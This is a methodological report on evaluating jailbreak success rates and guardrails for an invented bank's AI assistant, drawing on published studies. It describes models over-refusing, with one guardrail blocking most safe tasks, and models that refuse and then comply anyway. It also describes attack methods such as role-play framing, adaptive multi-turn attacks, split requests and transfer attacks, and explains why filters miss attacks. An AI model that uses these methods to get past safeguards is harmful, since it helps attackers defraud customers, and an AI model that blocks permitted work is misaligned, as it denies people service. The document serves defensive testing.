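The attack success rate (ASR) can depend heavily on how severe a violation must be to count. Varshney and colleagues scored answers from 1 for full compliance with policy to 5 for an explicit violation, with hedged or partial breaches in between. When GPT-4o had not seen the policies, 9.6% of its answers scored 5, but 37.6% scored 4 or 5. Testers who chose the threshold after seeing the answers could report either figure, so the bank should set it beforehand. The bank could count every breach in the ASR and report the severity levels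 separately.

### Hard cases

A definition that works for plain requests may still fail on awkward ones, so the bank should try it on examples before testing begins.

Fiction causes the most disagreement. Three of Rodriguez's team independently labelled 30 pairs of requests and answers, half of them plain and half using devices such as role-play or stories. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, about 0 is no better than chance), was 0.826 for the plain requests and 0.126 for the others. The sample was small, but the gap was wide enough that the researchers left the fictional requests out of their main study. A jailbreak tester can't do that, because role-play is among the more effective ways to make a model break a custom rule. Scale AI's graders ignore the cover story and score what the user is asking for. By the same principle, the bank should count a breach if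 an uncle in a story tells a character in the customer's position to buy a real fund, but not if the fund exists only in the story, because the customer then has no usable recommendation.

Testers can judge a partly useful answer by what the user still lacks. A phishing message that needs only a name and a link is usable, but a remark that such messages often sound urgent is not. Testers should also score the conversation as a whole, as Scale AI does, because attackers split a job into pieces that look harmless. If three partial answers add up to a working tool, testers should score them as if the model had provided the tool in one answer.

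Whether a confident but wrong answer counts as a violation depends on the rule. A recommendation based on false figures is still investment advice, and may do more damage than a sound one. But if the assistant invents an account of how the bank identifies suspicious payments, it has revealed nothing. To tell an invented answer from a leak, the judge needs the true answer for every goal about confidential information. Fraud instructions that could not work don't help the user and should not count as a successful attack, but the testers should still record that the model did not refuse.

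Whether repeating public information counts as a violation also depends on the rule. Repeating something from the bank's own website can't breach a confidentiality rule, but it can breach the investment rule, which covers what the bank tells its customers even if they could read it elsewhere. For general harms, an answer adds less when its information is already public, but it may still add something, because a model can collect scattered facts and put them in order.

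Some answers refuse and then give the forbidden content anyway. When Choi and colleagues examined failures on disguised forbidden requests, more than 60% of the failures by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 took this form. Two open-weight models usually complied without refusing. A test that searched answers for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would have scored most of the GPT-5 and Claude failures as passes. A refusal can also reveal forbidden information in its explanation. If a bank's assistant says it can't discuss the bank's checks on transfers just below a certain amount, it has revealed that the bank checks those transfers.

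Finally, two rules may apply to the same request. A customer might ask what a fund charges and whether to buy it. The assistant should give the fee and withhold the recommendation, so a complete refusal would be wrong too. *Beyond Single-Policy* handles this by writing a "handling contract" for each request $q$, which lists what the answer must include, $R_q$, and what it must avoid, $F_q$. If $H$ is what the answer actually does, the error is

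$$e_q = \mathbf{1}\big[R_q \not\subseteq H \ \text{ or } \ F_q \cap H \neq \emptyset\big]$$

which equals 1 if anything required is missing or anything forbidden is present, and 0 otherwise. For a jailbreak test, only the forbidden part counts towards the ASR. Missing information is a fault in service, and the bank should record it separately.

Some rules conflict. The bank might require its assistant to explain why a payment was blocked, yet forbid it to reveal how the bank identifies suspicious payments. If no answer satisfies both rules, the policy's owners, not the testers, have to decide which one takes precedence. The item can't be scored until they do.

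### What tests of custom rules have found

Varshney and colleagues tested how well six models follow custom rules in the system prompt, using 1,100 rules that a judge could check from the conversation alone. When given a single forbidden request, the models clearly broke the rules in 0.2% to 3.9% of answers. The researchers then had an AI attacker plan conversations of up to seven turns, starting with permitted questions and adapting to the answers. It could try up to five strategies for each rule, and one success was enough. Success rates rose to between 25.1% for GPT-4o and 84.4% for Qwen3-8B.

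The number of turns does not explain this rise, since rates stayed between 0.1% and 7.9% in a simpler version where two to four permitted questions led up to one forbidden request. Unlike that version, the planned attacks adapted to the model's answers and had several tries at each rule. The results are still a good reason for the bank to include planned conversations, because testing only single questions would have made all six models look safe.

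Choi and colleagues got much worse results from single requests. They wrote rules for eight invented organisations and tested seven models on 5,920 requests. The models handled at least 97% of plain permitted requests correctly, but only 13% to 40% of plain forbidden ones. When forbidden requests were disguised in one of six ways, such as a hypothetical scenario or an analogy, the figure fell to between 3% and 20%. For the invented bank, GPT-5, set to reason as little as possible, handled 17.0% of the plain forbidden requests correctly and 0.9% of the disguised ones.

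The two studies used different models and rules, and they also defined failure differently. Choi and colleagues required an explicit refusal as well as an answer that broke no rule, so an assistant that only changed the subject to permitted information would have failed. Varshney and colleagues counted only explicit violations as failures. This difference may explain part of the gap on plain requests. It explains little of the result for disguised requests, because nearly all the failures that Choi and colleagues examined by hand contained forbidden content or information that helped the user get it.

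*Beyond Single-Policy* suggests that testing one rule at a time misses many failures. In 1,000 labelled cases from working chatbots, 47.6% involved more than one rule, and these were about three times as likely to go wrong. The researchers then wrote 900 requests that each involved several rules and gave them to nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average error rate was 33.1%. They also tested five of the models on the same rules one at a time. Error rates for those five were 2% to 4% on single rules and 16% to 49% on combinations. Longer requests produced barely more errors than shorter ones, so length is unlikely to explain the difference. Most models did worst when they had to check a condition before giving information. All these error rates include answers that left out something required, so they overstate how often the models broke a prohibition.

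Rodriguez and colleagues tested 782 custom GPTs that people were already using. Custom GPTs are chatbots that users build from OpenAI's models by adding instructions, documents or connections to other services, without further training. The researchers put five plain requests to each chatbot and found at least one violation in 58.7% of them. The share was 98.0% for romantic chatbots, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones.

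The researchers repeated 688 sets of requests on GPT-4 without customisation and got the same verdict in 93% of cases. They conclude that most violations came from the underlying model. Their definition of a violation may also have added to the count. OpenAI's policy banned GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", but the expanded criteria also covered any romantic role-play. A general model that engages in romantic role-play when asked is not dedicated to it, so some responses recorded as violations may have broken the criteria but not the policy. The invented bank could make the same mistake whenever it expands a short rule, which is another reason for compliance staff to approve the expanded version.

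### Building the goal set

The goals should cover every rule that matters. The invented bank could choose ten of its rules and write ten goals for each to reach the 100 it needs. Some goals should involve a second rule, since real requests often do. Past transcripts show which subjects customers raise most, but the bank also needs goals for rare, severe breaches that no transcript contains.

Comparing violation rates across categories can mislead if the goals in one category are easier than those in another. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that test authors seldom match the difficulty of items across categories. If the assistant breaks policy on more refund goals than investment goals, the refund goals may just have been easier. The comparison is sounder if the goals in each category are typical of the forbidden requests that customers make.

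The test bank also needs permitted requests that resemble forbidden ones. Without them, an assistant that refused everything would get a perfect score. In Choi and colleagues' study, a filter that stopped about 97% of plain forbidden requests also cut GPT-5's correct handling of permitted look-alikes from 97% to 37%.

Testers can write a look-alike by taking a forbidden request and changing the detail that makes it forbidden. Choi and colleagues did this with a rule against medical diagnosis. In one of their look-alikes, a user describes a colleague who has collapsed with chest pain but asks only for the cardiac unit's phone number and the right entrance for the ambulance. A look-alike can also share a rule's vocabulary. *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* pairs a rule against access to temporary session files with a harmless request to store the user's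 own files temporarily. The invented bank writes one look-alike for each goal, 200 in all. For "Which of your funds should I buy?", the look-alike might be "Which of your funds has the lowest annual fee?"

People should check the labels. Choi and colleagues had a language model confirm that each look-alike was permitted, and human reviewers agreed with it 89.4% of the time. At that rate, reviewers might disagree with the model on about 20 of the bank's 200 look-alikes.

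The final test items must also stay out of the training data of both the model and the guardrails. Otherwise a good score may show only that the system has seen the items before. Chouldechova and colleagues describe how this can happen by accident when a development team adds a benchmark to the training data for a new version, which makes the benchmark useless for comparing that version with the old one. The bank should search its training transcripts for the test goals and close paraphrases of them. It may not be able to search the training data of a guardrail it has bought, so it should write its own items rather than rely on public benchmarks.

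*SafePyramid* includes fictional regulatory frameworks, so a guardrail has to read the rules it is given and can't rely on what it learned in training. Choi and colleagues held out a whole industry by training adapters on rules from seven of their eight organisations and testing them on the last, a telecoms company. Correct handling of disguised forbidden requests rose from 0% to about 60%, and the models could not have memorised the answers because the company's rules were not in the training data.

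Developers still need examples while they adjust prompts and filters. The benchmark *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* provides 18 extra requests for this purpose, one permitted and one forbidden for each of its nine rules. The invented bank should write a similar development set and keep its 200 goals for the final test. If the developers later train the model on a goal that the assistant failed, the testers should replace that goal before the next round.

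## Testing the same model with guardrails off and on

The invented bank's testers use its attack goals to test the fine-tuned model with the guardrails off and then with them on. They repeat both tests on the original chat model that the bank downloaded. Comparing the four results separates the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of the guardrails.

### Four tests with the same goals

In each test, the testers try the same 200 requests once each, with one request per goal. The table gives invented figures for the number of goals they reach and the one-shot rate.

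| | Guardrails off | Guardrails on |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12 (6%) | 5 (2.5%) |
| Fine-tuned model | 46 (23%) | 14 (7%) |

Each comparison between two cells answers a different question.

| Comparison | Violations | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Original and fine-tuned, guardrails off | 12 and 46 | How much did fine-tuning weaken the model itself? |
| Fine-tuned, guardrails off and on | 46 and 14 | How many of the assistant's violations do the guardrails stop? |
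| Original and fine-tuned, guardrails on | 5 and 14 | How much does fine-tuning add to what customers can obtain? |
| Original, guardrails off and on | 12 and 5 | Did the guardrails work about as well before fine-tuning? |

Fine-tuning adds 34 violations when the guardrails are off but only 9 when they are on. If the bank tested only guarded systems, it would find a modest increase and miss how much fine-tuning had changed the model.

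The guardrails stop 32 of the fine-tuned model's 46 violations (70%) and 7 of the original model's 12 (58%). This difference means little, since one more stop on the original model would have raised its rate to 67%. A large gap would be worth investigating, because fine-tuning might have changed the style of the forbidden answers and made them easier or harder for the output filter to detect.

The original model without guardrails (12 violations) and the finished assistant (14) differ in both the model and the guardrails, so their similar totals don't show that the filters have almost undone the damage. The kinds of failure may also differ. The original model's 12 might be mostly investment recommendations and the assistant's 14 mostly help with phishing. The bank should therefore fill in the four cells separately for general harms and for its own rules.

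Using the same requests in every test also lets testers track each goal across tests. A net rise of 34 failures could mean 34 new failures, or 40 new failures and 6 goals on which the fine-tuned model now behaves better.

### Keeping everything else the same

The comparisons are fair only if nothing else changes. Both models need the bank's system prompt, because the original model has no other source for the bank's rules. Without the prompt, the original model would break more of those rules, and fine-tuning would look less harmful than it was. The sampling temperature, maximum answer length and judge should also stay the same.

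Testers need to check that the guardrails are actually off in the "off" condition. Microsoft applies default filters to every text model in its Azure OpenAI service, so a tester who adds no filters is still testing a guarded model. Microsoft suggests confirming that the filters are active by sending a prompt that should trigger them. The same prompt can also confirm that they are off.

Hosted systems can change between tests. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports results from 542 biology prompts that the biosecurity organisation runs regularly on many models. Most scores barely changed between 6 October and 5 November 2026, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%. A team that ran its unguarded test in October and its guarded test in November could have mistaken such a change for an effect of its own guardrail.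 The invented bank runs the model on its own computers, but if it rents its filters from a provider, it should run all four tests within a few days of each other.

Some guardrails change during a test. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that stores past attacks and compares new requests with them. When its output stage stops an attack that its input stage missed, it adds the request to the store. Starting with an empty store, the guardrail caught 3.3% of attacks at first and 80% after about 90 attack prompts. This is useful in deployment, but in a test the early requests would train the filter to stop later ones, so the result would depend on the order of the requests. Testers should switch off this learning or restore the same starting state before each run.

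### Why test a model that no customer will use

The bank can dismiss the unguarded model's 46 violations as hypothetical only if every request will pass through working filters and the bank needs to know only what customers can obtain today. Managers who argue that only the 14 matter, because customers will never use the unguarded model, are assuming both.

Filters do not always work. Staff can misconfigure them, an overloaded filter may let requests through unchecked, and a manager may loosen the settings after customers complain. Another department may reuse the model in an internal tool with no filters at all. In each case, violations rise from 14 towards 46, and the bank can't estimate how far they could rise unless it has tested the unguarded model.

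Even if its filters were perfectly reliable, the bank would need the guardrails-off result to decide what to fix. Suppose a second bank's assistant also produces 14 violations with guardrails on, but only 16 with them off. Its model is much sounder, but its filters stop almost nothing. The first bank should therefore repair its model, while the second should improve its filters. If somebody found a way past both sets of filters, customers could reach about 46 goals at the first bank and 16 at the second.

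The unguarded test supplies the model's own forbidden answers, which the output filter will have to recognise. Testing the filters alone on a standard collection of harmful texts would take less work, but a filter's catch rate depends on the texts it checks, and a fine-tuned model may phrase a forbidden answer like an ordinary customer service reply.

The managers are right that 14 is the better measure of what customers can obtain. A high unguarded rate does not have to rule out a launch, since the bank may have deliberately left some rules to the filters. Chang and colleagues chose models with weak built-in protection to make the guardrail's effect clearer. A model that refused almost everything would score near zero with the guardrail off or on, so testing it would reveal little about the guardrail.

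### Which filter stopped which violation

Of the 46 violations by the invented bank's fine-tuned model, the input filter stops 20 (43%) and the output filter stops 12 of the remaining 26 (46%), so 14 reach customers. For simplicity, the example assumes that the model answers each request identically in both tests. In practice its answers would vary, and a few goals might succeed only with the guardrails on.

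The testers needed the unguarded test to make this count. A request blocked at the input never reaches the model, so only the unguarded test shows whether blocking it prevented a violation. The input filter may also have blocked some of the other 154 requests, which the model handled correctly by itself. Those blocks would add to the filter's total but would not lower the attack success rate (ASR).

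Detailed logs help testers count filter blocks separately from refusals written by the model. Azure, for example, marks its filters' blocks with a "content_filter" code. The category named with the block can also show when a filter caught a request by luck. If a violence filter stops a phishing request, it probably reacted to an incidental word and may miss a similar request that doesn't contain it.

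Counting by stage credits each stopped violation only to the first filter that stopped it. Suppose the output filter could also have stopped 15 of the 20 violations that the input filter stopped. Removing the input filter would then raise the number of delivered violations from 14 to 19, not to 34. The testers can find this overlap by running each filter separately on all 46 saved requests and answers.

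### Filters that miss the same requests

Multiplying the miss rates of two filters can give the wrong estimate of their combined protection. In the example with the overlap of 15, the input filter alone misses 26 of the 46 violations (57%), and the output filter alone misses 19 (41%). Together they miss 14 violations, but multiplying the two rates gives 23%, or about 11.

Multiplying in this way works only if the filters' misses are independent. The general rule is

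$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{input misses}) \times P(\text{output misses} \mid \text{input misses})$$

where the last term is the output filter's miss rate on the violations that got past the input filter. Here that is 14 out of 26, or 54%. It is higher than 41% because the violations left over are harder to detect.

Two filters tend to miss the same requests when one feature of the conversation weakens both. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters for harmful content on eight languages, not including Polish, and warns that quality may vary in others. A customer who writes in Polish will usually get an answer in Polish, so both filters may work less well. Both may also miss an attack that looks like a routine banking question if the answer looks routine too.

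Chang and colleagues tested GuardrailAgent, which filters in two stages, on more than 1,400 attacks. With the open-weight model ChatGLM3-6B, the input stage caught 93.1% of them and the two stages together caught 93.9%. The output stage seems to add less than one percentage point, but many of the attacks would have failed without any guardrail. The researchers therefore built a smaller set from attacks that had drawn unsafe answers from the model, which is how the bank's 46 were selected. They also ran Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, and OpenAI's moderation service on this set.

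| Guardrail | Missed at input | Share of those caught at output | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardrailAgent | 13.7% | 15.9% | 88.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.8% | 13.7% | 64.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 56.2% | 3.1% | 45.5% |

In all three, the output stage caught fewer than one in six of the attacks that got past the input stage. Shared blind spots could explain this, but so could output filters that are weak on every kind of attack. To tell which, the researchers would have to run each output filter on the attacks its input filter caught.

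A fourth system, AutoDefense, gives some indirect evidence for shared blind spots. It has no input filter and checks every answer, and it caught 47.3% of the whole set. Chang and colleagues expected this higher figure because AutoDefense also checks answers to attacks that an input filter would have stopped. However, AutoDefense is a different filter and may simply be better at checking answers. A team that put it behind GuardrailAgent's input stage and multiplied the miss rates would expect 13.7% × 52.7%, or about 7%, of these attacks to get through. If AutoDefense missed nearly all the attacks that the input stage missed, the real figure would be nearly 13.7%.

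Both stages should also be measured in the same run. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the target, Chang and colleagues report that Llama Guard 4 caught 69.4% of attacks at the input and 69.1% overall. An attack counts as caught overall if either stage flags it, so within one run the overall figure can't be lower than the input figure. Either the two figures come from different runs or one of them is wrong.

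### Blocked attacks and completed harm

An attack that gets past a guardrail may still fail to cause harm for other reasons. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the two outcomes separately. An embodied agent is an AI system that controls a robot or, as in this benchmark, a simulated body in a virtual home. The researchers kept the agent fixed and attached six guardrails to it one at a time, testing some in several configurations. They then attacked the agent with altered versions of 300 dangerous household instructions, using five attack methods.

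The bypass rate is the share of attacks in which the guardrail never intervened. The hazard success rate is the share in which the harm occurred, such as a fire in the virtual kitchen. When GPT-4o planned the agent's actions, more than half of the attacks failed even without a guardrail, for a hazard success rate of 47.7%.

One version of Llama Guard 3 Vision, which checked the text of each instruction before the agent made a plan, intervened in 60% of attacks. The hazard success rate fell by only about 28 percentage points from the baseline without guardrails, to 20.1%, so more than half of the interventions probably stopped attacks that would have failed anyway. Reporting only the interventions would have made the guardrail appear to prevent about twice as much harm as it did.

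RoboGuard, which checks the agent's plan against safety rules, showed the opposite pattern. It intervened in only 18% of attacks, yet the hazard success rate fell by 24 points, to 23.9%, which is more than those interventions could directly account for. Wang and colleagues credit RoboGuard's ability to send a plan back so the agent can make a safer one. That would explain the result if their count of interventions leaves out some of this replanning, but the agent's behaviour may also have varied between runs.

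The same distinction applies at the invented bank whenever a filter alters an answer. If the output filter removes a fund's name from a recommendation, the testers should judge the remaining text, which may still break the rule by recommending a type of investment. If the bank later lets the assistant issue refunds, completed harm will include the money the assistant pays out as well as the promises it makes.

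### Replaying saved attacks and attacking the live system

The bank can run its guarded tests in two ways. In a replay, the testers pass the saved requests from the unguarded test through the input filter, then pass the saved answers to any requests that weren't blocked through the output filter. They don't need to run the model again. In a live test, they send requests to the complete assistant and record what comes back.

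Because replay uses fixed answers, any difference between two replays comes from the filters. Testers can compare two products or try ten settings in an afternoon. Replay is also the easiest way to find the overlap between filters. For single questions and filters that only pass or block, a replay should give much the same result as a live test, apart from random variation in the answers.

The two methods give different results when a block changes the rest of the conversation. Suppose a saved attack takes seven turns and the input filter blocks the third. The remaining turns refer to answers that the assistant never gave, so the tester has to stop the replay there and count the attack as a failure. A live attacker could reword the third message and continue. Replay therefore tends to overstate a guardrail's protection against adaptive attacks.

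Replay also misses faults in how the parts of the system are connected. The live assistant might send the output filter only the first part of a long answer, or show text to the customer before the filter has finished checking it. Either fault can let harmful text reach the customer, even if the filter works perfectly on saved text.

Many published results are closer to replay than to a live attack on the guarded system. One attack method in Wang and colleagues' benchmark rewrote its instructions over ten rounds, but in response to the agent's planning model rather than to each guardrail. Chang and colleagues adapted attacks to their guardrail by swapping in synonyms so that requests looked less like the stored examples. More requests got past the comparison with those examples, but the input stage as a whole caught slightly more attacks, perhaps because the rewording made them easier for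 its other check to recognise. This is encouraging, but the rewording targeted only one part of the guardrail.

The invented bank should use replay to diagnose and adjust its filters, and a live test to produce the figure it gives to managers. It should label each result with the method used, because the two kinds of result are not interchangeable.

### False blocks

The testers also run the 200 permitted look-alikes through the same four tests. With guardrails off, any false block is a refusal by the model. Turning them on adds false blocks by the filters. Fine-tuning may reduce false blocks while letting more prohibited requests through, because a model that has become less cautious refuses fewer requests of both kinds.

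Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a similar public benchmark of 450 prompts, including harmless requests that sound dangerous and unsafe requests that resemble them. The lab lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well. The results the lab uses also come from models run without a system prompt, so they would not show how a bank's instructions affect false blocks.

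Look-alikes are deliberately difficult, so the bank also needs a sample of ordinary messages to estimate how often customers will meet a false block. Even a low rate matters, because permitted messages greatly outnumber attacks. Suppose customers send 100,000 messages, of which 100 are real attempts to break the rules. A guardrail catches 70% of the attempts and wrongly stops 1% of the permitted messages. It makes 70 correct blocks and 999 wrong ones, or 1,069 in all, so only 6.5% of its blocks are right. In general,

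$$\text{share of blocks that are right} = \frac{aC}{aC + (1-a)F}$$

where $a$ is the share of messages that are attempts, $C$ is the share of attempts caught and $F$ is the share of permitted messages wrongly stopped.

The same guardrail would look far better on a test set with equal numbers of forbidden and permitted requests. With 200 of each, it would make 140 correct blocks and two wrong ones, so about 99% of its blocks would be correct. $C$ and $F$ would stay the same, and only the mixture of messages would change. Testers should therefore report the two rates separately and calculate the share of correct blocks from the expected traffic. That share also matters when the bank decides what to do after a block. If it suspended the account behind every blocked message, it would suspend about 14 honest customers for each dishonest one, assuming that every message came from a different person.

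The false-block rate matters a lot when comparing published guardrails. On 1,000 harmless prompts, Chang and colleagues found rates of 1.6% for GuardrailAgent, 2.2% for OpenAI Moderation and 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. If these rates and the catch rates across all the ChatGLM3-6B attacks held for the 100,000 messages, GuardrailAgent would stop 94 attempts and about 1,600 permitted messages, while Llama Guard 4 would stop 72 attempts and about 100 permitted messages. The figures for real customers could be quite different, because the 0.1% represents a single prompt and a language model wrote the prompts. For comparison, the Anthropic filter that flagged 0.05% of real traffic could make at most 50 false blocks in 100,000 messages.

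Measuring false blocks also requires an unguarded baseline. Wang and colleagues gave their agent 300 safe tasks, and it completed 64.8% of them with no guardrail and 63.8% with AgentSpec, a guardrail that checks each action against fixed rules. AgentSpec lowered completion by only one percentage point, but without the baseline it might seem to have caused all the failures, which were more than a third of the tasks.

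RoboSafe, which also checks each action but uses a language model, had the lowest hazard success rate in the benchmark (5.8%), so a report on attacks alone would have ranked it first. However, it blocked 91% of the safe instructions, and the agent completed only 11.3% of the safe tasks.

Where a filter is placed can matter as much as which filter is used. The text-only version of Llama Guard 3 Vision wrongly blocked 2.7% of safe instructions when it checked them before planning, and 21.7% when it checked the agent's finished plan. The later check gave no better protection: the hazard success rate was 21.2%, compared with 20.1% for the earlier check. The bank can't assume that a filter that wrongly blocks few requests will also wrongly block few answers.

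Guardrails also delay answers to honest users, and testers can measure this delay in the same runs. GuardrailAgent took an average of 6.8 seconds to check a request and 3.6 seconds to check an answer, which would add more than ten seconds to a bank customer's wait.

### Choosing a threshold

Many filters give each message a risk score and block it if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more permitted messages, because the scores of the two groups overlap. The table extends the invented example to a stricter and a more lenient threshold, again with 100 attempts in 100,000 messages.

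| Setting | Attempts caught | Permitted messages stopped | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60 | 200 | 23% |
| Middle | 70 | 999 | 6.5% |
| Strict | 85 | 3,996 | 2.1% |

The middle threshold catches ten more attempts than the lenient one but adds 799 false blocks, or about 80 for each extra attempt caught. The strict threshold catches another 15 but adds 2,997 more false blocks, or about 200 each. The strict threshold is worthwhile only if the bank considers a missed attempt at least 200 times as bad as a false block. The bank may think this of working instructions for fraud but not of a casual remark about a fund, so different rules may need different thresholds.

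Microsoft's example of low-severity self-harm content is a message from a bereaved person who is having thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice. A filter strict enough to block low-severity content would block that request for help.

Changing a filter's threshold only exchanges missed attacks for blocked harmless prompts, or the reverse. Switching to a different filter can reduce or increase both kinds of error. In Chang and colleagues' tests, OpenAI Moderation caught fewer attacks than Llama Guard 4 and also stopped more harmless prompts.

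Ambiguous requests are a likely source of both errors. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) argue in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* that a filter can err in either direction if it settles too early on one reading of a request. They trained a model to write the best case for both an innocent reading and a harmful one before deciding between them. The model outperformed existing guardrails on three moderation benchmarks. When it classifies a request as unsafe, it also lists the words that led to the decision, which could help the bank's testers see why a filter keeps blocking honest questions about fraud.

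The testers should choose the threshold on the development set, not on the 200 final goals.

### Combined scores and who refused

Some published comparisons of AI models merge results on harmful and harmless requests into one score. Artificial Analysis' Safety Index, introduced in *Toward a safer future* (2026), combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives refusals more weight. The index draws on five evaluations, one of which tests whether refusals hold up against common attack techniques.

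A combined score keeps a model that refuses everything from ranking first, but two models can get the same score with very different mixes of errors. The invented bank would need both error rates, since it may value false blocks differently. The index also covers only harms that are almost universally condemned and omits areas where the right answer is a matter of judgment, so it gives no evidence about rules such as the ban on investment advice.

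Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, and open-weight models on local computers without safety classifiers. This reflects what a motivated attacker could do, because anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters off. But where a developer's service includes filters, its index compares a guarded proprietary model with an unguarded open-weight one, so the proprietary model could score higher even if the open-weight model were better at refusing without filters.

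Artificial Analysis also separates refusals by the model from refusals by the API, the interface through which programs send requests to a hosted model. API refusals come from a guardrail outside the model. If the bank considers fine-tuning a proprietary model, it should look at this split before the overall score. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's own refusals but does not alter a separate filter, so two models with equal scores could have very different scores after training on the bank's transcripts.

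## Attack effort: attempts, knowledge and cost

The invented bank's testers reached 14 of 200 goals (7%) against the guarded assistant, with one request per goal. A real customer can reword a refused request and try again, and a more determined one can look up published jailbreaks or practise on a similar model. The 7% doesn't reflect any of this extra effort, so the bank has to decide which attackers its test should represent.

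### Who attacks, and with what

A threat model describes those attackers and what they want. Chouldechova and colleagues define one for jailbreaking as $\mathcal{M} = (s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C})$, where $s$ is the true standard of success, such as an expert's ruling on whether an answer breaks the policy. $\mathcal{D}$ is the population of goals that matter, of which the tested goals are a sample. $\mathcal{C}$ covers the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's information, resources and limits.

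A threat model and a rule for combining attempts together define a probability that attackers will succeed. The attack success rate (ASR) is an estimate of this probability, which statisticians call the estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to drug trials, in which the survival rate among the patients matters because it estimates the rate among similar patients elsewhere. Comparing three-year survival under one drug with two-year survival under another would be an obvious mistake. Jailbreak researchers often make the equivalent mistake because they calculate a rate before stating what it should estimate.

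The bank's written definitions already supply $s$, and its 200 goals stand in for $\mathcal{D}$. For the conditions, it might describe three invented attackers.

| | Casual customer | Persistent customer | Skilled outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | No jailbreaks | Published jailbreaks | Jailbreak research, and which open-weight model the bank started from |
| Access | The bank's app | The bank's app | The app and a private copy of the original model |
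| Attempts per goal | 1 | 10 | 100, spread over several accounts |
| Adapts to answers | No | Rewords requests by hand | Searches for wordings with software |

The bank can't see or limit what the outsider does with the private copy, so the outsider could make thousands of attempts on it and bring only the best attack to the app. Researchers call this a transfer attack. The copy lacks the bank's fine-tuning, system prompt and filters, so some attacks will fail on the real assistant. Others may still work because an adapted model can inherit weaknesses from its original, as Ma and colleagues found with merged versions of Qwen. The bank can simulate this attacker by letting its testers develop attacks on the original model before they try them on the assistant.

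### One attempt and many

Suppose that one try at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, and that every further try has the same chance whatever happened before. The probability that at least one of $K$ tries succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p$ at 7% and ten tries, this comes to 52%. That means a persistent customer could reach about half of the goals in the bank's test, but only if every goal were equally easy. If the assistant always fails on the same 14 goals and never on the others, ten tries reach the same 14 goals as one try. The table shows both extremes and an invented case between them.

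| How the 7% comes about | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal succeeds 7% of the time | 7% | 52% | 97% |
| 10 goals succeed half the time, 90 succeed 10% of the time, 100 never do | 7% | 34% | 50% |
| 14 goals always succeed, 186 never do | 7% | 7% | 7% |

When testers repeat identical requests, the expected any-of-K rate must lie between the top and bottom rows. Extra attempts add most when every goal has the same chance of success, and nothing when each goal either always or never succeeds. For ten attempts the range is 7% to 52%, which is too wide to guide a decision, so the bank has to make the ten attempts. An attacker who learns from each refusal could exceed the upper limit, because later attempts would have a better chance of success than the first.

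Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. They gave 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models and collected 49 answers to each request under each of 49 combinations of sampling settings. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% under most settings, while the any-of-49 rate rose as the settings made the answers more random. Randomness reduced the chance of success on many requests but raised it slightly on others where it had been almost zero. The average therefore hardly changed, but 49 tries are enough to turn many small chances into likely successes. A bank that compared two temperature settings only by their one-shot rates could miss a large difference in what a persistent customer can get.

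The rate the bank needs depends on the harm. An honest customer who wants to know which fund to buy will probably ask once, so the one-shot rate suits the ban on investment advice. A fraudster who wants to learn how the bank identifies suspicious payments will keep trying, and can tell everyone else after one success. For a secret like this, the attempt budget should cover all attackers together. If 100 people each make one attempt with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one learns the secret is 63%.

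For the same reason, a rate should be published with its attack budget. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for example, labels its misuse figures as the chance of a break within one attempt.

### The best of 392 answers against one

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two attack methods on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. One method left the request unchanged and varied the model's sampling settings. The other searched for a string of characters to add to the request. The original study reported success rates of 89% for varying the settings and 31% for adding a string, and concluded that varying the settings was more effective.

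For that method, the original researchers generated eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 answers per request. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and a separate judge ruled on it. For the rival method, they ran 500 search steps and then generated one answer from the final result. The 89% is therefore close to the rate at which at least one of 392 answers succeeds, while the 31% is the success rate for a single answer.

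That many tries can produce a high success rate by themselves. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. A fairer test would have counted the rival as successful if any of 392 strings from its search had worked. Chouldechova and colleagues show only that the published figures are not enough to tell which method was better, not that the rival would have won.

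### What the attack adds

A plain request sent once is too weak a baseline for an attack that gets many tries. A sound test runs each goal in three ways:

1. The plain request, sent once.
2. The plain request, sent as many times as the attack's budget allows.
3. The attack, with the same budget.

In another invented result, plain requests reach 10 of the bank's 200 goals on the first try and 24 within ten tries, while a jailbreak reaches 30 within ten tries. The jailbreak seems to add 20 goals when compared with a single plain request, but it adds only six when both get ten tries. The other 14 came from repeating the plain request, and blocking the jailbreak would not stop a customer from asking again.

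Many studies do not compare jailbreaks with repeating the plain request. One large evaluation allowed 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries for each goal but sent each plain request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent that study's 160 plain requests 50 times each to a small Llama 2 chat model, using settings that made its answers more varied. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on the same model, and most of the others below 60%.

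The two teams used different judges, so the five-point gap is approximate. The reviewers had also found many borderline or harmless items in this set of requests, which may have raised both figures. Even so, the result is strong evidence that a jailbreak may contribute little to its high any-of-50 rate.

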